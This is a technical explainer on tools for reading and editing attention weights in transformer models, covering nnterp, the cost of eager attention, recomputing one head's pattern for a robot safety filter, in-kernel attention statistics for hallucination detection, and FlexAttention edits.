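Hugging Face models have different names for the same parts. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around nnsight that gives the parts standard names across more than 50 model variants. It also makes what the parts return more consistent.

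Those differences can cause more trouble than the names. From version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tensor instead of a tuple (a Python list of fixed length) containing that tensor. Code that took item 0 of the tuple to get the tensor would now take item 0 of the tensor, which is the first text in the batch. This raises no error, and Dumas reports that it caused bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day.

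nnterp provides attention patterns through a setting called `enable_attention_probs`, which is off by default. According to nnterp's *Documentation*, turning it on loads the model with eager attention. nnterp then uses `.source` to find the variable that holds the pattern, and the user can read or overwrite it as `model.attention_probabilities[layer]`.

Reading patterns this way depends on the exact code of each model, so a new release of Transformers can break it just by renaming a variable, as Dumas warns. The library changes often, and Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.2 on 6 November 2026. A study that uses this method should therefore record the versions it used. The `print_source()` command, shown in nnterp's *Advanced Features*, prints the code around the variable and is worth running after an update.

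Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp, but access to attention patterns was still unfinished for four of them (DBRX, GPT-OSS, StableLM and the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen2). The list includes no DeepSeek models. For an unlisted model, the user has to find the line that computes the attention weights, usually just after dropout (a step that randomly zeroes some weights during training), and write a short function that points to it.

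nnterp runs four tests when it loads a model:

- Module outputs have the expected shapes.
- Each row of attention weights sums to 1.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality.

Dumas calls these sanity checks and says they may miss subtle bugs in the attention hook. The sum test is particularly weak because softmax rows sum to 1 whatever the scores are. A pattern with no causal mask, or one computed without dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, would pass. The test can also fail a correct pattern, as with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, which adds a learned term to the softmax denominator so that its weights on actual tokens sum to less than 1.

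### Removing attention to the first token

nnterp gives an example that edits the pattern in layer 5 of GPT-2. Slightly shortened, it is:

```python
p = model.attention_probabilities[5]
p[:, :, :, 0] = 0
p /= p.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
```

The four indices in the brackets are the text, head, query and key. The second line sets every head's attention weights on the first token to 0, and the third line rescales each row to sum to 1 again.

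In the running example, zeroing the first weight and rescaling the others changes the weights from 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 to 0, 0.119 and 0.881, and the head output rises from 24.21 to 28.81. Setting the first score to $-\infty$ before softmax would give exactly the same weights. Researchers can therefore use nnterp to run Crosbie and Shutova's experiment, which blocked the induction pattern before softmax, even though nnterp exposes the pattern only after softmax.

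There is a mistake in the example, though. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row is 1 followed by zeros. The second line makes the whole row 0, and the third divides 0 by 0, which gives NaN ("not a number"). In the next layer, every other token compares its query with the first token's key, which is now NaN, and softmax spreads this across the whole row. By the end, all the model's predictions should be NaN. The remedy is to leave the first row alone:

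```python
p[:, :, 1:, 0] = 0
```

To edit only head 7, the user would write `p[:, 7, 1:, 0] = 0`. The rescaling can stay as it is, because the other heads' rows already sum to 1. These lines overwrite the original pattern, so a user who wants to keep it has to copy it first.

The example also assumes that the first token is in column 0. If a batch contains texts of different lengths and is padded on the left, column 0 holds padding for all but the longest texts. The model already gives padding a weight of 0, so the edit does nothing for the shorter texts.

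Softmax could produce the edited row, unlike a row that sums to 0.335, but the edited row may still be atypical for the model. If a head had put 0.99 of its weight on the first token, rescaling would multiply all its other weights by 100, and the head would copy large amounts from tokens that had received almost no weight. Checking the original weight on the first token helps when interpreting the edit's effects.

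### What eager attention costs

nnterp itself adds little to the running time, according to Dumas, so nearly all the cost comes from eager attention. Dao and colleagues' timings from 2022 covered only the attention step, on an older GPU. A rough estimate for a whole model can start from how much data the eager code moves.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. When it runs on one text in a 16-bit format, the eager code in Transformers writes the attention scores, scales them, adds the mask, computes softmax in 32 bits, converts the result back to 16 bits and multiplies it by the values. Together, these steps move about 12 times the size of the 16-bit attention pattern to and from main memory. At 4,096 tokens that is 12 GiB per layer and about 410 GB for the model. An NVIDIA H100 can move 3.35 TB per second, so this takes about 0.12 seconds. The rest of the forward pass needs about $6 \times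 10^{13}$ operations, which also take about 0.12 seconds if the GPU reaches half its maximum speed, so eager attention roughly doubles the time at this length.

During softmax, the eager code also has to keep three tables in memory at once: the 16-bit scores, the 32-bit result and the copy converted back to 16 bits. Together they take four times as much memory as the finished pattern.

| Text length (tokens) | Extra time for the forward pass | Peak memory for one layer's tables | Memory to keep all 32 patterns |
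|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 25% | 0.25 GiB | 2 GiB |
| 4,096 | 100% | 4 GiB | 32 GiB |
| 8,192 | 200% | 16 GiB | 128 GiB |
| 16,384 | 400% | 64 GiB | 512 GiB |

These timing estimates ignore the fused kernel's own running time and assume that the GPU reaches its full memory speed, so real timings could easily differ from them by a factor of two. The memory estimates should be more accurate. The model's weights take another 16 GB, so an 80 GB GPU can handle a text of 8,192 tokens but not one of 16,384.

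Memory use also depends on which attention patterns the researcher keeps. With `output_attentions=True`, the library holds every layer's pattern until the forward pass ends (the last column of the table). With nnterp, the user can save one layer's pattern, or a single head's, and let PyTorch free the rest. At 8,192 tokens, one head's pattern takes 128 MiB. But the peak memory stays the same, because eager attention still builds each layer's full tables in turn.

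Most of this overhead occurs during prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt. During decode, the model processes one new query at a time, so each head computes a single row of the pattern. At 4,096 tokens, the rows for all 32 heads take 256 KiB in total.

There's little reason to avoid eager attention for short prompts. For long documents and agent transcripts, the researcher may have to switch a single layer to eager attention with a custom function, or use one of the methods that keep the fused kernel.

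### How far the eager run departs from the fast one

Hugging Face describes all attention implementations as performing the same computation. They are mathematically equivalent, but their rounding differs. Dumas presents nnterp as preserving the exact behaviour of Hugging Face's models, and it does use their original code. With the attention setting on, however, it matches the eager version, while most people run the model with SDPA or FlashAttention.

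Users have noticed such differences. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Output logits differ significantly for differenet attn_implementations on image inputs*, one user compared the logits (the raw scores for each candidate next word) of FlashAttention and SDPA. Another reported that the logits changed whenever they asked for attention weights, and suspected that the request had switched the model to eager attention. This is plausible, because older versions of Transformers did this for some models, so asking for the weights changed the computation the user wanted to observe. Newer versions give a warning and no weights, which is less convenient but avoids this problem.

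A small rounding difference can change a model's choice of word because 16-bit formats are coarse. In BF16, which many models use, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The smallest possible change to a logit around 20 is therefore 0.125, which shifts the odds between two candidate words by 13%, enough to reverse a near tie.

Such changes add up over a long text. Suppose, for illustration, that the two versions rank a different token first at one position in 1,000. Their answers would then diverge within the first 1,000 tokens 63% of the time.

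If a study concerns one particular answer, such as a rare case of a model lying, it's safer to generate the answer with the fast code, save its tokens and then run the complete text through the eager model in a single pass. If the researcher generated the answer again with eager attention, the new text could differ from the original. If the fast model always chose its most likely token, the researcher can also count the positions where the eager model would have chosen a different one. There should be no such positions where the head's behaviour matters most.

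Rounding differences matter much less for large average effects. If 1% of a model's answers flip between versions, accuracy can change by at most one percentage point. The 31.6-point drop that Crosbie and Shutova found after removing induction heads would still be clear. An effect of half a point might disappear, and heads with nearly equal effects might change order in a ranking.

The most direct check is to repeat the behavioural experiment with both eager and fused attention, which is simple if the intervention removes a whole head. Editing the attention pattern requires eager attention, but if the edit is confined to one layer, the researcher can save the resulting head output and substitute it in a run with the fused kernel. The pattern affects later layers only through that output, so the substitution reproduces the experiment in the model that people use.

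Eager attention and SDPA can also give different outputs at masked positions. In *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a forum user found that GPT-2's outputs had changed between versions 4.41.0 and 4.42.0 of Transformers, but only at masked positions. Switching back to eager attention restored the old outputs. Rounding would affect all positions, so SDPA and eager attention probably fill in different values for masked tokens. The model's predictions don't depend on those positions, but a researcher who averages a head's output over a batch, for instance to replace the head with its mean, would get a different average unless they exclude the masked positions.

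Running both versions in a 32-bit format is a good way to tell rounding error from a bug. Rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller there than in BF16, so the difference between the versions should almost disappear. If it doesn't, there is a bug, such as a missing mask or a wrong scaling factor. FlashAttention doesn't support 32-bit numbers, but SDPA has another fused kernel that does.

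## A robot safety filter: recomputing one head's pattern after the fused pass

A researcher who needs only one head's pattern can keep the fused kernel instead of running the model with eager attention. They save enough data to rebuild that head's queries and keys, then calculate the weights after the model has finished. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to stop a robot arm from hitting things.

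The robot runs π0.5, a vision-language-action model. This transformer takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. A safety filter has to identify the object the robot is reaching for, because the robot should touch that object and avoid all the others. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model for this, which was so slow that they ran it only once, at the start of a task. Park and colleagues' system, KNOWS, identifies the object from a single attention head inside π0.5.

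### How they chose the head

Park and colleagues had 144 heads to choose from, judging by the open reimplementation OpenTau, which has 18 layers of 8 query heads. They ran four simulated episodes, one for each task in a benchmark suite, and recorded every head's attention. They then averaged how much attention each head gave to the relevant object, which was the target while the arm was reaching and the destination while it was placing. Head 3 of layer 12 scored highest, and they used it in all their main experiments, including three suites that played no part in the choice.

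Four episodes is a small sample, but a later test supports the choice. In 80 episodes of longer tasks, Park and colleagues recorded the head's attention without using it. Its focus on the target early in an episode distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its focus on the destination, which didn't matter yet, gave only 0.55. The head therefore seems to follow the current target rather than just whatever stands out in the image.

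### Rebuilding one block of the pattern

KNOWS recovers the attention weights in four steps:

1. During the normal pass, hooks save the input to each attention module. This includes the image and instruction tokens, and the action tokens from which the model decodes its movements.
2. After the model has returned its movements, the code multiplies the saved action tokens by layer 12's query matrix and the saved image tokens by its key matrix.
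3. It applies the model's position encoding and matches the query head to the key head it uses.
4. It calculates the scores between action tokens and the patches of one camera image, and applies softmax to them.

With 8 action tokens and 256 image patches, for example, this block has only 2,048 weights. π0.5 refines its movements over several runs of the action layers, in a diffusion-type process, and the queries change each time. A replication should therefore record which run the queries come from.

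KNOWS then adds up the attention on each object over the last few frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that size alone doesn't raise an object's score. If one object scores clearly higher than the others, KNOWS takes it as the target. Otherwise it treats every object as an obstacle.

Recovering the attention takes 0.8 ms each time the model runs, compared with 243 ms for the model itself. The robot moves 20 times a second, so each step has 50 ms. The rest of the safety filter takes 49.3 ms, most of it spent on finding objects in the image and calculating a safe movement. Recovering the attention adds an average of only 0.1 ms per step, because each run of the model supplies movements for eight steps. If the robot makes all eight movements before running the model again, KNOWS gets a new attention reading only every 0.4 seconds.

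With moving obstacles, the robot using KNOWS hit something in 27% of episodes on average, compared with 71% for a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. The paper reports this difference in percentage points as a "43%" improvement. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed filter, at 27% against 21%, while the unfiltered robot hit something in 82% of episodes. It isn't clear how much of the gain with moving obstacles is due to the attention head, because KNOWS also tracks objects as they move, and Park and colleagues didn't test a filter that tracks objects but identifies the target in some other way.

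### Softmax over part of a row

The model's softmax covers every token an action token can attend to, including the instruction and the other camera's image. KNOWS applies softmax to the patches of one image only. Its weights are therefore shares of the head's attention to that image, and they add up to 1 even if the head hardly attended to the image.

Suppose a researcher recomputes the weights in the running example from only the first two keys, whose scores are 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, while the model used 0.245 and 0.090. The ratio between the two weights is still correct, at 2.72, but each weight is about three times too large. The head would have had these weights if key 3 had been masked.

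For a single row, this makes no difference to which object ranks highest. But KNOWS has to combine the rows of several action tokens into one image, and each row is off by a different factor. Suppose there are two action tokens and two objects, A and B:

| | True weight on A | True weight on B | Image-only weight on A | Image-only weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action token 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
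| Action token 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.205 | 0.120 | 0.433 | 0.567 |

The true weights favour A, but the image-only weights favour B, because the second token counts as much as the first even though it puts only 5% of its attention on the image. The same can happen when KNOWS adds up frames. Using image-only weights also weakens the safeguard of treating everything as an obstacle when no object is clearly ahead, since a head that gives the image 2% of its attention can still produce a clear leader. The practical effect depends on the share of attention that head 3 usually gives to the image.

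The kernel's LSE gives the exact weights, if the caller has asked the kernel to return it. In the example the LSE is 2.408, so:

$$p_1 = e^{1 - 2.408} = 0.245, \qquad p_2 = e^{0 - 2.408} = 0.090$$

These weights add up to 0.335, so the head gave about a third of its attention to these two keys. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to look up individual weights after a fused pass.

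A researcher who has already normalised a block can still correct it if they kept the block's own LSE. Here that LSE is $\ln(e^1 + e^0)$ = 1.313, and multiplying the block by $e^{1.313 - 2.408}$ = 0.335 turns 0.731 and 0.269 into 0.245 and 0.090.

If the kernel doesn't return the LSE, the alternative is to calculate the scores for the entire row and keep only the part of interest. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) does this in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system uses eight attention heads of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to find which source word each draft word corresponds to, and holds the draft back if it runs ahead of the speaker. On 78 test prompts, 17% of the heads' attention fell on source words and 81% on other parts of the prompt. Softmax over the source words alone would have turned that 17% into 100%.

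Their results also support recomputing only a few heads. Recomputing all 336 instead of eight increased the translation delay by about 180 ms and barely changed quality (0.885 against 0.879 on a standard measure).

Some measurements don't need the correction. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that recomputes 41 heads of an IBM model to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. The example divides the attention on the original instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the user's text. If the code does this division separately for each head, the softmax denominator cancels, so a partial block gives the right answer.

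### What the recomputation has to copy from the model

The formula for a score is simple, but most current models add something to it, and a recomputation has to include every addition.

- Position encoding: most models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that does this only in its local layers, which see a limited stretch of text. Applying the rotation in one of its global layers would give wrong scores.
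- Query-key normalisation: Gemma 4 rescales each query and key to a standard size before comparing them, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).
- Score capping: Gemma 2 replaces each score $s$ with $50\tanh(s/50)$, so that none can exceed 50. A score of 2 hardly changes, but a score of 60 becomes 41.7. Leaving out the cap therefore affects only heads with very large scores, and a test on other heads would miss the mistake.
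- Sliding windows: in every second layer of gpt-oss, a token can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains.
- Learned sinks: the extra term in gpt-oss's softmax denominator is $e^s$, where $s$ is a learned number for each head (the sink), in the notation of *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026). The model discards the sink's share without rescaling the other weights, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes. With $s$ = 1, the weights in the example would be 0.197, 0.072 and 0.534, which sum to 0.803. Anyone using a kernel's LSE with such a model has to check that it includes the sink.
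- Head mapping: when several query heads share a key head, the code has to pair them correctly, and the pairing can vary between layers. Gemma 4 31B has 32 query heads throughout, but 16 key-value heads in its local layers and 4 in its global ones, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). Counting from 0, query head 7 uses key head 3 in a local layer and key head 0 in a global one.

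Mapping is easy in π0.5, where all 8 query heads in a layer share one key head.

What a researcher saves determines how much of this list they have to deal with. KNOWS saves the input to the attention module, so it has to repeat everything from the query and key matrices onwards. Fuxa and Macháček save the queries and keys just before the kernel uses them, after the model has applied normalisation and position encoding, but they still have to reproduce the scaling and the masks. Saving later is usually safer and sometimes the only option. In Gemma 4 E4B, 18 of the 42 layers reuse keys and values from other layers, so nobody can rebuild those keys from the layer's own input.

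A custom attention function in Transformers can also save the queries and keys at this point, before it calls the fused kernel.

### Checking the weights against the head output

The fused kernel does store the head's output, so researchers can use it to check a recomputation. They calculate a full row of weights, multiply it by the values and compare the result with the kernel's output for the same query.

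In the example, the correct weights give 0.245 × 10 + 0.090 × 20 + 0.665 × 30 = 24.21, which matches the kernel's output. The weights calculated earlier without the division by $\sqrt{d}$ give 27.5.

The check requires the full row. The two-key block gives 12.69 with its own softmax and 4.25 after the LSE correction, and neither matches the kernel's output because key 3's contribution is missing. For KNOWS, a full row would include the instruction, both cameras and the action tokens. A researcher could run this check on a few queries during development and then compute only the block they need.

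Small differences come from rounding. When Volodichev and colleagues compared attention outputs with a 64-bit reference, their fused kernel was off by at most 0.0005 on average, and code that stored the full pattern in a 16-bit format was off by 0.0035. Such errors scale with the values, so a researcher should also check the relative difference. A gap of a few tenths of a percent is normal in BF16, but the 14% gap between 24.21 and 27.5 means there is a bug.

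The test text also matters. A 100-token text can't reveal a missing 128-token window, because every token would fall inside the window anyway. If all the tokens have nearly the same value vectors, almost any weights give the right output. Even with varied value vectors, different rows of weights can in principle produce the same output when a row has more weights than the head output has numbers. A bug is very unlikely to leave the output correct for many queries at once, so testing several queries on a long text should be enough.

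In models with gated attention, such as Muse Glimmer, the gate usually rescales the head output before the output projection. A hook on the projection's input would capture the rescaled output, which is the wrong value for this comparison, so the researcher has to take the output directly from the kernel.

Fuxa and Macháček instead checked their weights by running the same prompts through Hugging Face's version of the model. The weights differed by at most 0.012 and by less than 0.0004 on average, and the system accepted the same draft words. This test checks the weights directly, but it compares two runs that may round differently, while the head-output check uses only the run that the researcher wants to explain.

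### Reading without editing

KNOWS calculates the pattern after π0.5 has chosen its movements, so it can't change the pattern during that pass. The safety filter changes the robot's movement instead. To test different attention weights, a researcher can substitute an edited head output in another run, as with a pattern edited under eager attention. They could also recompute the pattern earlier, between the kernel and the output projection, but then their code would replace part of the model's attention, not just observe it.

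## FlashAttention with Statistics: measuring and editing attention inside the kernel

Recomputing a pattern after the fused pass works well for one head, but some studies need measurements from every head, though rarely the patterns themselves. A tool that looks for made-up answers, for example, might use only the share of attention that each head puts on the source document, which is one number per query instead of thousands. Volodichev and colleagues modified a FlashAttention-2 kernel to calculate such summaries without storing any pattern. Their kernel only measures attention. Researchers who want to change attention inside a fused kernel can use FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that compiles a user's function into the kernel.

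Volodichev and colleagues wanted to detect hallucinations, which they define as answers that the supplied text doesn't support. A small model, the proxy, reads a prompt containing the source text and a question, followed by an answer that another model has written. The kernel calculates summaries only for queries in the answer. Queries in the prompt can't attend to the answer, so an ordinary fused kernel handles them.

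### Four ways to calculate a summary

Volodichev and colleagues sort summaries into four tiers by how much work they add to the forward pass.

| Tier | Extra work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fused | Updates a few running totals during the pass | Share of attention on the prompt, entropy, largest weight |
| Lookup | Recomputes a few chosen scores per query afterwards | Weight on the previous token or on the first token |
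| Rescore | Recomputes every score afterwards | Column sums (the total attention each key receives) |
| Dense | Stores the pattern | Measures that treat the pattern as a graph |

Lookups use the LSE the same way that recomputing a single head does. The lookup kernel reads only the queries, keys and LSE, so it works after any fused kernel that returns the LSE.

The tiers describe this code, and some summaries could move to a less demanding tier. For instance, summing the five largest weights in each row would need only five running numbers per query, but Volodichev and colleagues calculate the sum from a stored pattern instead of in the fused pass.

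### Adding up the share of attention on the prompt

During the pass, the kernel doesn't yet know any final weight. For each key it has $e^{s_j - m}$, where $m$ is the largest score so far, and this differs from the final weight by a factor that depends on the rest of the row. But the factor is the same for every key in the row, so the kernel can add first and divide at the end. That is how it handles the normaliser $\ell$, and it can treat the prompt's share the same way by keeping one more total, $A$, which includes only keys in the prompt:

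$$A' = e^{m-m'}A + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{tile and prompt}} e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad \text{prompt share} = \frac{A}{\ell}$$

Suppose keys 1 and 2 in the example belong to the prompt and key 3 to the answer. After the first tile, $A$ and $\ell$ are both 1.368. The second tile raises the maximum from 1 to 2, so the kernel multiplies both by 0.368, which gives 0.503. Key 3 then adds 1 to $\ell$ but nothing to $A$. The prompt's share of attention is 0.503 / 1.503 = 0.335, which equals the sum of the weights on keys 1 and 2 (0.245 + 0.090).

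The same method works for any total of the form "weight times some function of the position and score". It gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a row is, because the logarithm of a weight is just $s_j - \text{LSE}$:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j = \text{LSE} - \sum_j p_j s_j$$

In the example, the entropy is 2.408 − 1.575 = 0.83, compared with ln 3 = 1.10 if the three weights were equal. The method also works for squared weights if the kernel also squares the correction factor.

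If the kernel keeps $m$ exactly equal to the largest score, that score contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the normaliser. The largest weight is then $1/\ell$, or 1 / 1.503 = 0.665 in the example, and the kernel can compute it without an extra total. FlashAttention-4 postpones small corrections to $m$, so it would end the example with a normaliser of 4.086. There, $1/\ell$ would give 0.245, which is key 1's weight rather than the largest. A developer who moves this code to such a kernel has to track the maximum separately.

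### Why column sums need a second pass

A key's column sum is the total attention it receives from all queries. Researchers use it to find attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of the text's content. Adding first and dividing later doesn't work for column sums, because each query has a different correction factor.

Suppose query A has the usual scores of 1, 0 and 2, and query B has scores of 1, 0 and 0 for the same keys.

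| | Key 1's unnormalised weight after tile 1 | Key 1's final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Query A | 1 | 0.245 |
| Query B | 1 | 0.576 |
| Column sum | 2 | 0.821 |

After the first tile, the two queries look identical. If the kernel added their weights then, it would get 2, and it could not later correct that sum to 0.821 without each query's separate contribution. It would have to keep the two numbers separate until both rows were finished, which for a whole text means storing all the scores.

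Volodichev and colleagues therefore run another kernel once every query's LSE is final. It holds one tile of keys on the chip, goes through the queries, recomputes each score and adds up $e^{s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i}$. Counting the weights above a threshold would also need a second pass, because each weight depends on the final LSE.

They adapted this loop from FlashAttention's backward pass, which already computes a weighted version of the column sum. The gradient for value $v_j$ is $\sum_i p_{ij}\, g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at head output $i$. If every entry of every $g_i$ is 1, each entry of the value gradient equals the column sum $\sum_i p_{ij}$. So an unmodified FlashAttention library should be able to give column sums if a researcher runs the backward pass with an output gradient of all ones and reads the value gradients, as long as each head has its own values.

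### Column sums for deciding what to forget

Column sums are also useful for saving memory. In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train and run models whose KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens) has a fixed size. When the cache is full, a rule called H2O discards the tokens that have received the least attention so far, and each head can discard different ones. Seeger and colleagues know of no fast kernel that returns the column sums H2O needs. Existing H2O code uses plain attention instead, which is slow, and they think this is the main reason few people use the rule.

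Their own code calculates the sums in Triton, alongside a kernel from FlashInfer, a library of attention code for running models. Training steps with H2O took 1–4% longer than with simple rules that keep the first and the most recent tokens. This percentage is relative to the whole training step, so it is a poor measure of how much time the kernel itself adds.

They also describe a method that uses FlexAttention and needs no new kernel:

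1. Run attention normally and save each query's LSE, $\lambda_i$.
2. Run it again with queries and keys swapped, the mask reversed and $e^{-\lambda_i}$ in place of the values. This returns an output $y_j$ and an LSE $\mu_j$ for each key.
3. Multiply $y_j$ by $e^{\mu_j}$ to get the column sum.

For key 1 in the example, the two queries have LSEs of 2.408 and 1.551, so their stand-in values are 0.090 and 0.212. Both scores are 1, so the swapped attention call weights these values equally and returns their average, 0.151. The swapped call's LSE is 1.693, so the total attention key 1 receives from the two queries is 0.151 × $e^{1.693}$ = 0.821. The method takes at most twice as long as one ordinary attention call.

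Seeger and colleagues suggest that kernel developers could return column sums from the forward pass as "a straightforward add-on". They sketch, but haven't built, a design that keeps a query tile's unnormalised weights for all keys until the rows are finished. This may be harder than it sounds, because for 128 queries and the 32,768 keys in their cache, those weights take 8 MiB per head in a 16-bit format, and a Blackwell processor has only 232 KB of shared memory. The kernel would have to send the weights to main memory, so recomputing the scores seems more practical.

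Raw column sums also favour early tokens, because more queries can attend to them. Volodichev and colleagues divide each sum by the number of answer queries that can attend to the key. Seeger and colleagues tested a similar correction for the time a token had spent in the cache. It raised accuracy from 16.3% to 38.5% on one question-answering dataset with texts of about 128,000 tokens.

### What the summaries cost

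Volodichev and colleagues measured the overhead on an H100, mainly with Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads each. For every head, they calculated column sums and the other statistics that five published hallucination detectors use.

| Model | Added time at 2,000 tokens | Added time at 35,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 170% | 6% |

The percentages are high for short texts because the code adds roughly 50–60 ms to every forward pass, whatever the length. The CPU spends nearly all of this time running Python and launching small GPU kernels. On inputs of 90–253 tokens, the 8B model's pass took 108 ms instead of 33 ms, but the GPU was busy for only 5 ms longer. Compiled code could remove most of the difference.

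The 1.4% also depends on the answers being short compared with the prompts, since the kernel calculates no summaries for prompt queries. In a separate test of one attention layer shaped like Qwen3-8B's, the answer made up 30% of a text of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The fused and lookup summaries together added 12–20% to the layer's time, or 39–44% with column sums. Summaries for every query would probably slow attention by at least that much.

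The saved statistics take 22.5 KiB per answer token for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. Storing one answer token's attention weights over a 35,000-token text would take about 77 MiB for the same heads.

On one long sample, with 785 answer tokens in a text of 7,200, the kernels added 53 ms and 23 MiB to the forward pass, while code that stored attention patterns added 501 ms and 2.1 GiB. The latter already limited its memory use by building only the answer's rows, one layer at a time, and freeing them before the next layer. Keeping the full patterns of every layer, as `output_attentions=True` does, would take 152 GiB at 8,400 tokens. For answers of up to roughly 100 tokens, the two methods took about equally long.

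### Eager attention as a reference

The fused summaries were also more accurate than those from stored patterns. Volodichev and colleagues compared both with a 64-bit calculation from the same queries and keys. These are the average errors for whichever type of input and text length gave the worst result:

| Summary | From stored BF16 weights | From the kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.0022 | 0.00000013 |
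| Entropy | 0.016 | 0.0000035 |
| Largest weight | 0.0043 | 0.00000015 |
| Column sum | 0.00022 | 0.000000066 |

The kernels' errors are about 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller because the kernels add up 32-bit weights that never leave the chip. The other method first rounds every weight to BF16, and the rounding errors may not cancel. If a head attends equally to 3,000 tokens, each weight should be 0.00033333, but the nearest BF16 number is 0.00033379. All 3,000 weights are rounded up, so the row sums to 1.0014 instead of 1.

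Eager attention in Transformers rounds its weights in the same way, so it's a poor standard for testing a new tool. If the tool's prompt share differs from the eager one by 0.002, the tool's value may well be correct. Recomputing the weights in 32 or 64 bits from the same queries and keys gives a better standard.

However, a more accurate weight recomputed in higher precision may not be the one the model used. An eager model rounds the normalised weights before multiplying them by the values, whereas a fused kernel rounds before dividing by the normaliser.

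This rounding shouldn't affect many published findings. When Volodichev and colleagues ranked heads by their average statistics, the stored patterns gave almost the same order as the 64-bit reference, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998. The rounding matters more for claims about differences of a few thousandths.

The new kernel also slightly reduces faithfulness, because it replaces the model's usual kernel for the answer tokens and may round their head outputs differently. A researcher who needs only lookups or column sums can avoid this by keeping the usual kernel, if it returns the LSE.

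### Whether the summaries help to detect hallucinations

Volodichev and colleagues tested four Qwen3 proxies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. For each of the 12 pairings of proxy and benchmark, they trained simple classifiers with and without attention summaries and compared their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a classifier catches more hallucinations and falls as it raises more false alarms. Adding attention summaries improved F1 by a statistically significant amount in 6 of the 12 pairings and never significantly reduced it.

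The value of this result depends on what information the classifier already had. On RAGTruth QA, adding seven summaries from induction heads to classifiers that used only the proxy's next-word probabilities raised F1 by 0.07–0.13 for all four proxies, from a baseline of 0.43–0.47. When the classifier already had hidden states (vectors from the residual stream), the same summaries gave a significant gain for only two proxies. On HaluBench, column sums from all heads added 0.035 and 0.050 to the hidden-state classifiers of the two largest proxies. There were no significant gains on TRIVIA+.

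Attention significantly improved on hidden states alone in 4 of the 12 pairings. This count seems more relevant, because researchers can read hidden states under any kernel with almost no overhead. The test sets were small, so real but modest gains could have gone undetected.

A head whose attention to the prompt seems to track whether an answer is supported may do so only on the data used to find it. Lookback Lens, one of the five published detectors, compares how much a head attends to the prompt and to the answer so far. Volodichev and colleagues chose up to 10 heads for it using one source of questions, then tested those heads on five other sources. Its average AUROC fell by 0.15, to 0.51, which is about chance.

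The code also has several practical limits:

- It needs the complete answer, so it can't calculate summaries token by token while a model is writing. The running totals from separate parts of a text can be merged, which would make a version for generation possible, but nobody on the project has written it.
- It doesn't support sliding windows or capped scores. Layers that use them run their normal attention and return no summaries, which rules out every second layer of gpt-oss.
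- It supports only heads of 64, 128 or 256 numbers.

### Blocking one head's attention with FlexAttention

FlexAttention lets a user write a short Python function that changes attention scores, and PyTorch compiles this function into a fused kernel. According to PyTorch's introduction to the tool, the function receives one score at a time, with the indices of its text, head, query and key, and returns the score that softmax should use. This is enough to block a single connection in a single head. The following code stops head 7 from attending from token 40 to token 12, counting from 0:

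```python
def block_pair(score, b, h, q_idx, kv_idx):
    hit = (h == 7) & (q_idx == 40) & (kv_idx == 12)
    return torch.where(hit, -float("inf"), score)

z, aux = flex_attention(q, k, v,
    score_mod=block_pair, block_mask=causal,
    return_aux=AuxRequest(lse=True))
```

The kernel applies the function to each tile of scores on the chip, so the full table is never stored in main memory. The user has to compile `flex_attention` with `torch.compile` to get the fused version. FlexAttention doesn't add a causal mask by default, so the code passes one as `causal`.

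A researcher can use this call inside a custom attention function in Transformers, for one layer or for all of them.

Other edits from earlier studies can be written the same way. Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to certain scores in every head, and one more condition would limit the bonus to a single head. Blocking an induction pattern, as Crosbie and Shutova did, requires the function to look up the tokens at two positions. FlexAttention supports something similar, the document mask, which stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same batch.

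Older code sets `return_lse=True` to get the LSE. PyTorch's documentation now lists this option as deprecated and recommends `return_aux=AuxRequest(lse=True)`. The same request can also return the largest score for each query, which can be combined with the LSE to compute the query's largest attention weight without a special kernel.

A researcher can also use the LSE to calculate how much attention an edit removed. Blocking key 3 in the example lowers the LSE from 2.408 to 1.313, and $e^{1.313 - 2.408}$ = 0.335 is the share of the original attention that went to the remaining keys. The edit therefore removed 66.5% of the row's attention. If it had removed only 0.1%, the researcher would have little reason to expect an effect. This comparison requires both runs to have the same queries and keys, which is true in the first edited layer but generally not in later ones.

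### Edits that depend on the finished weights

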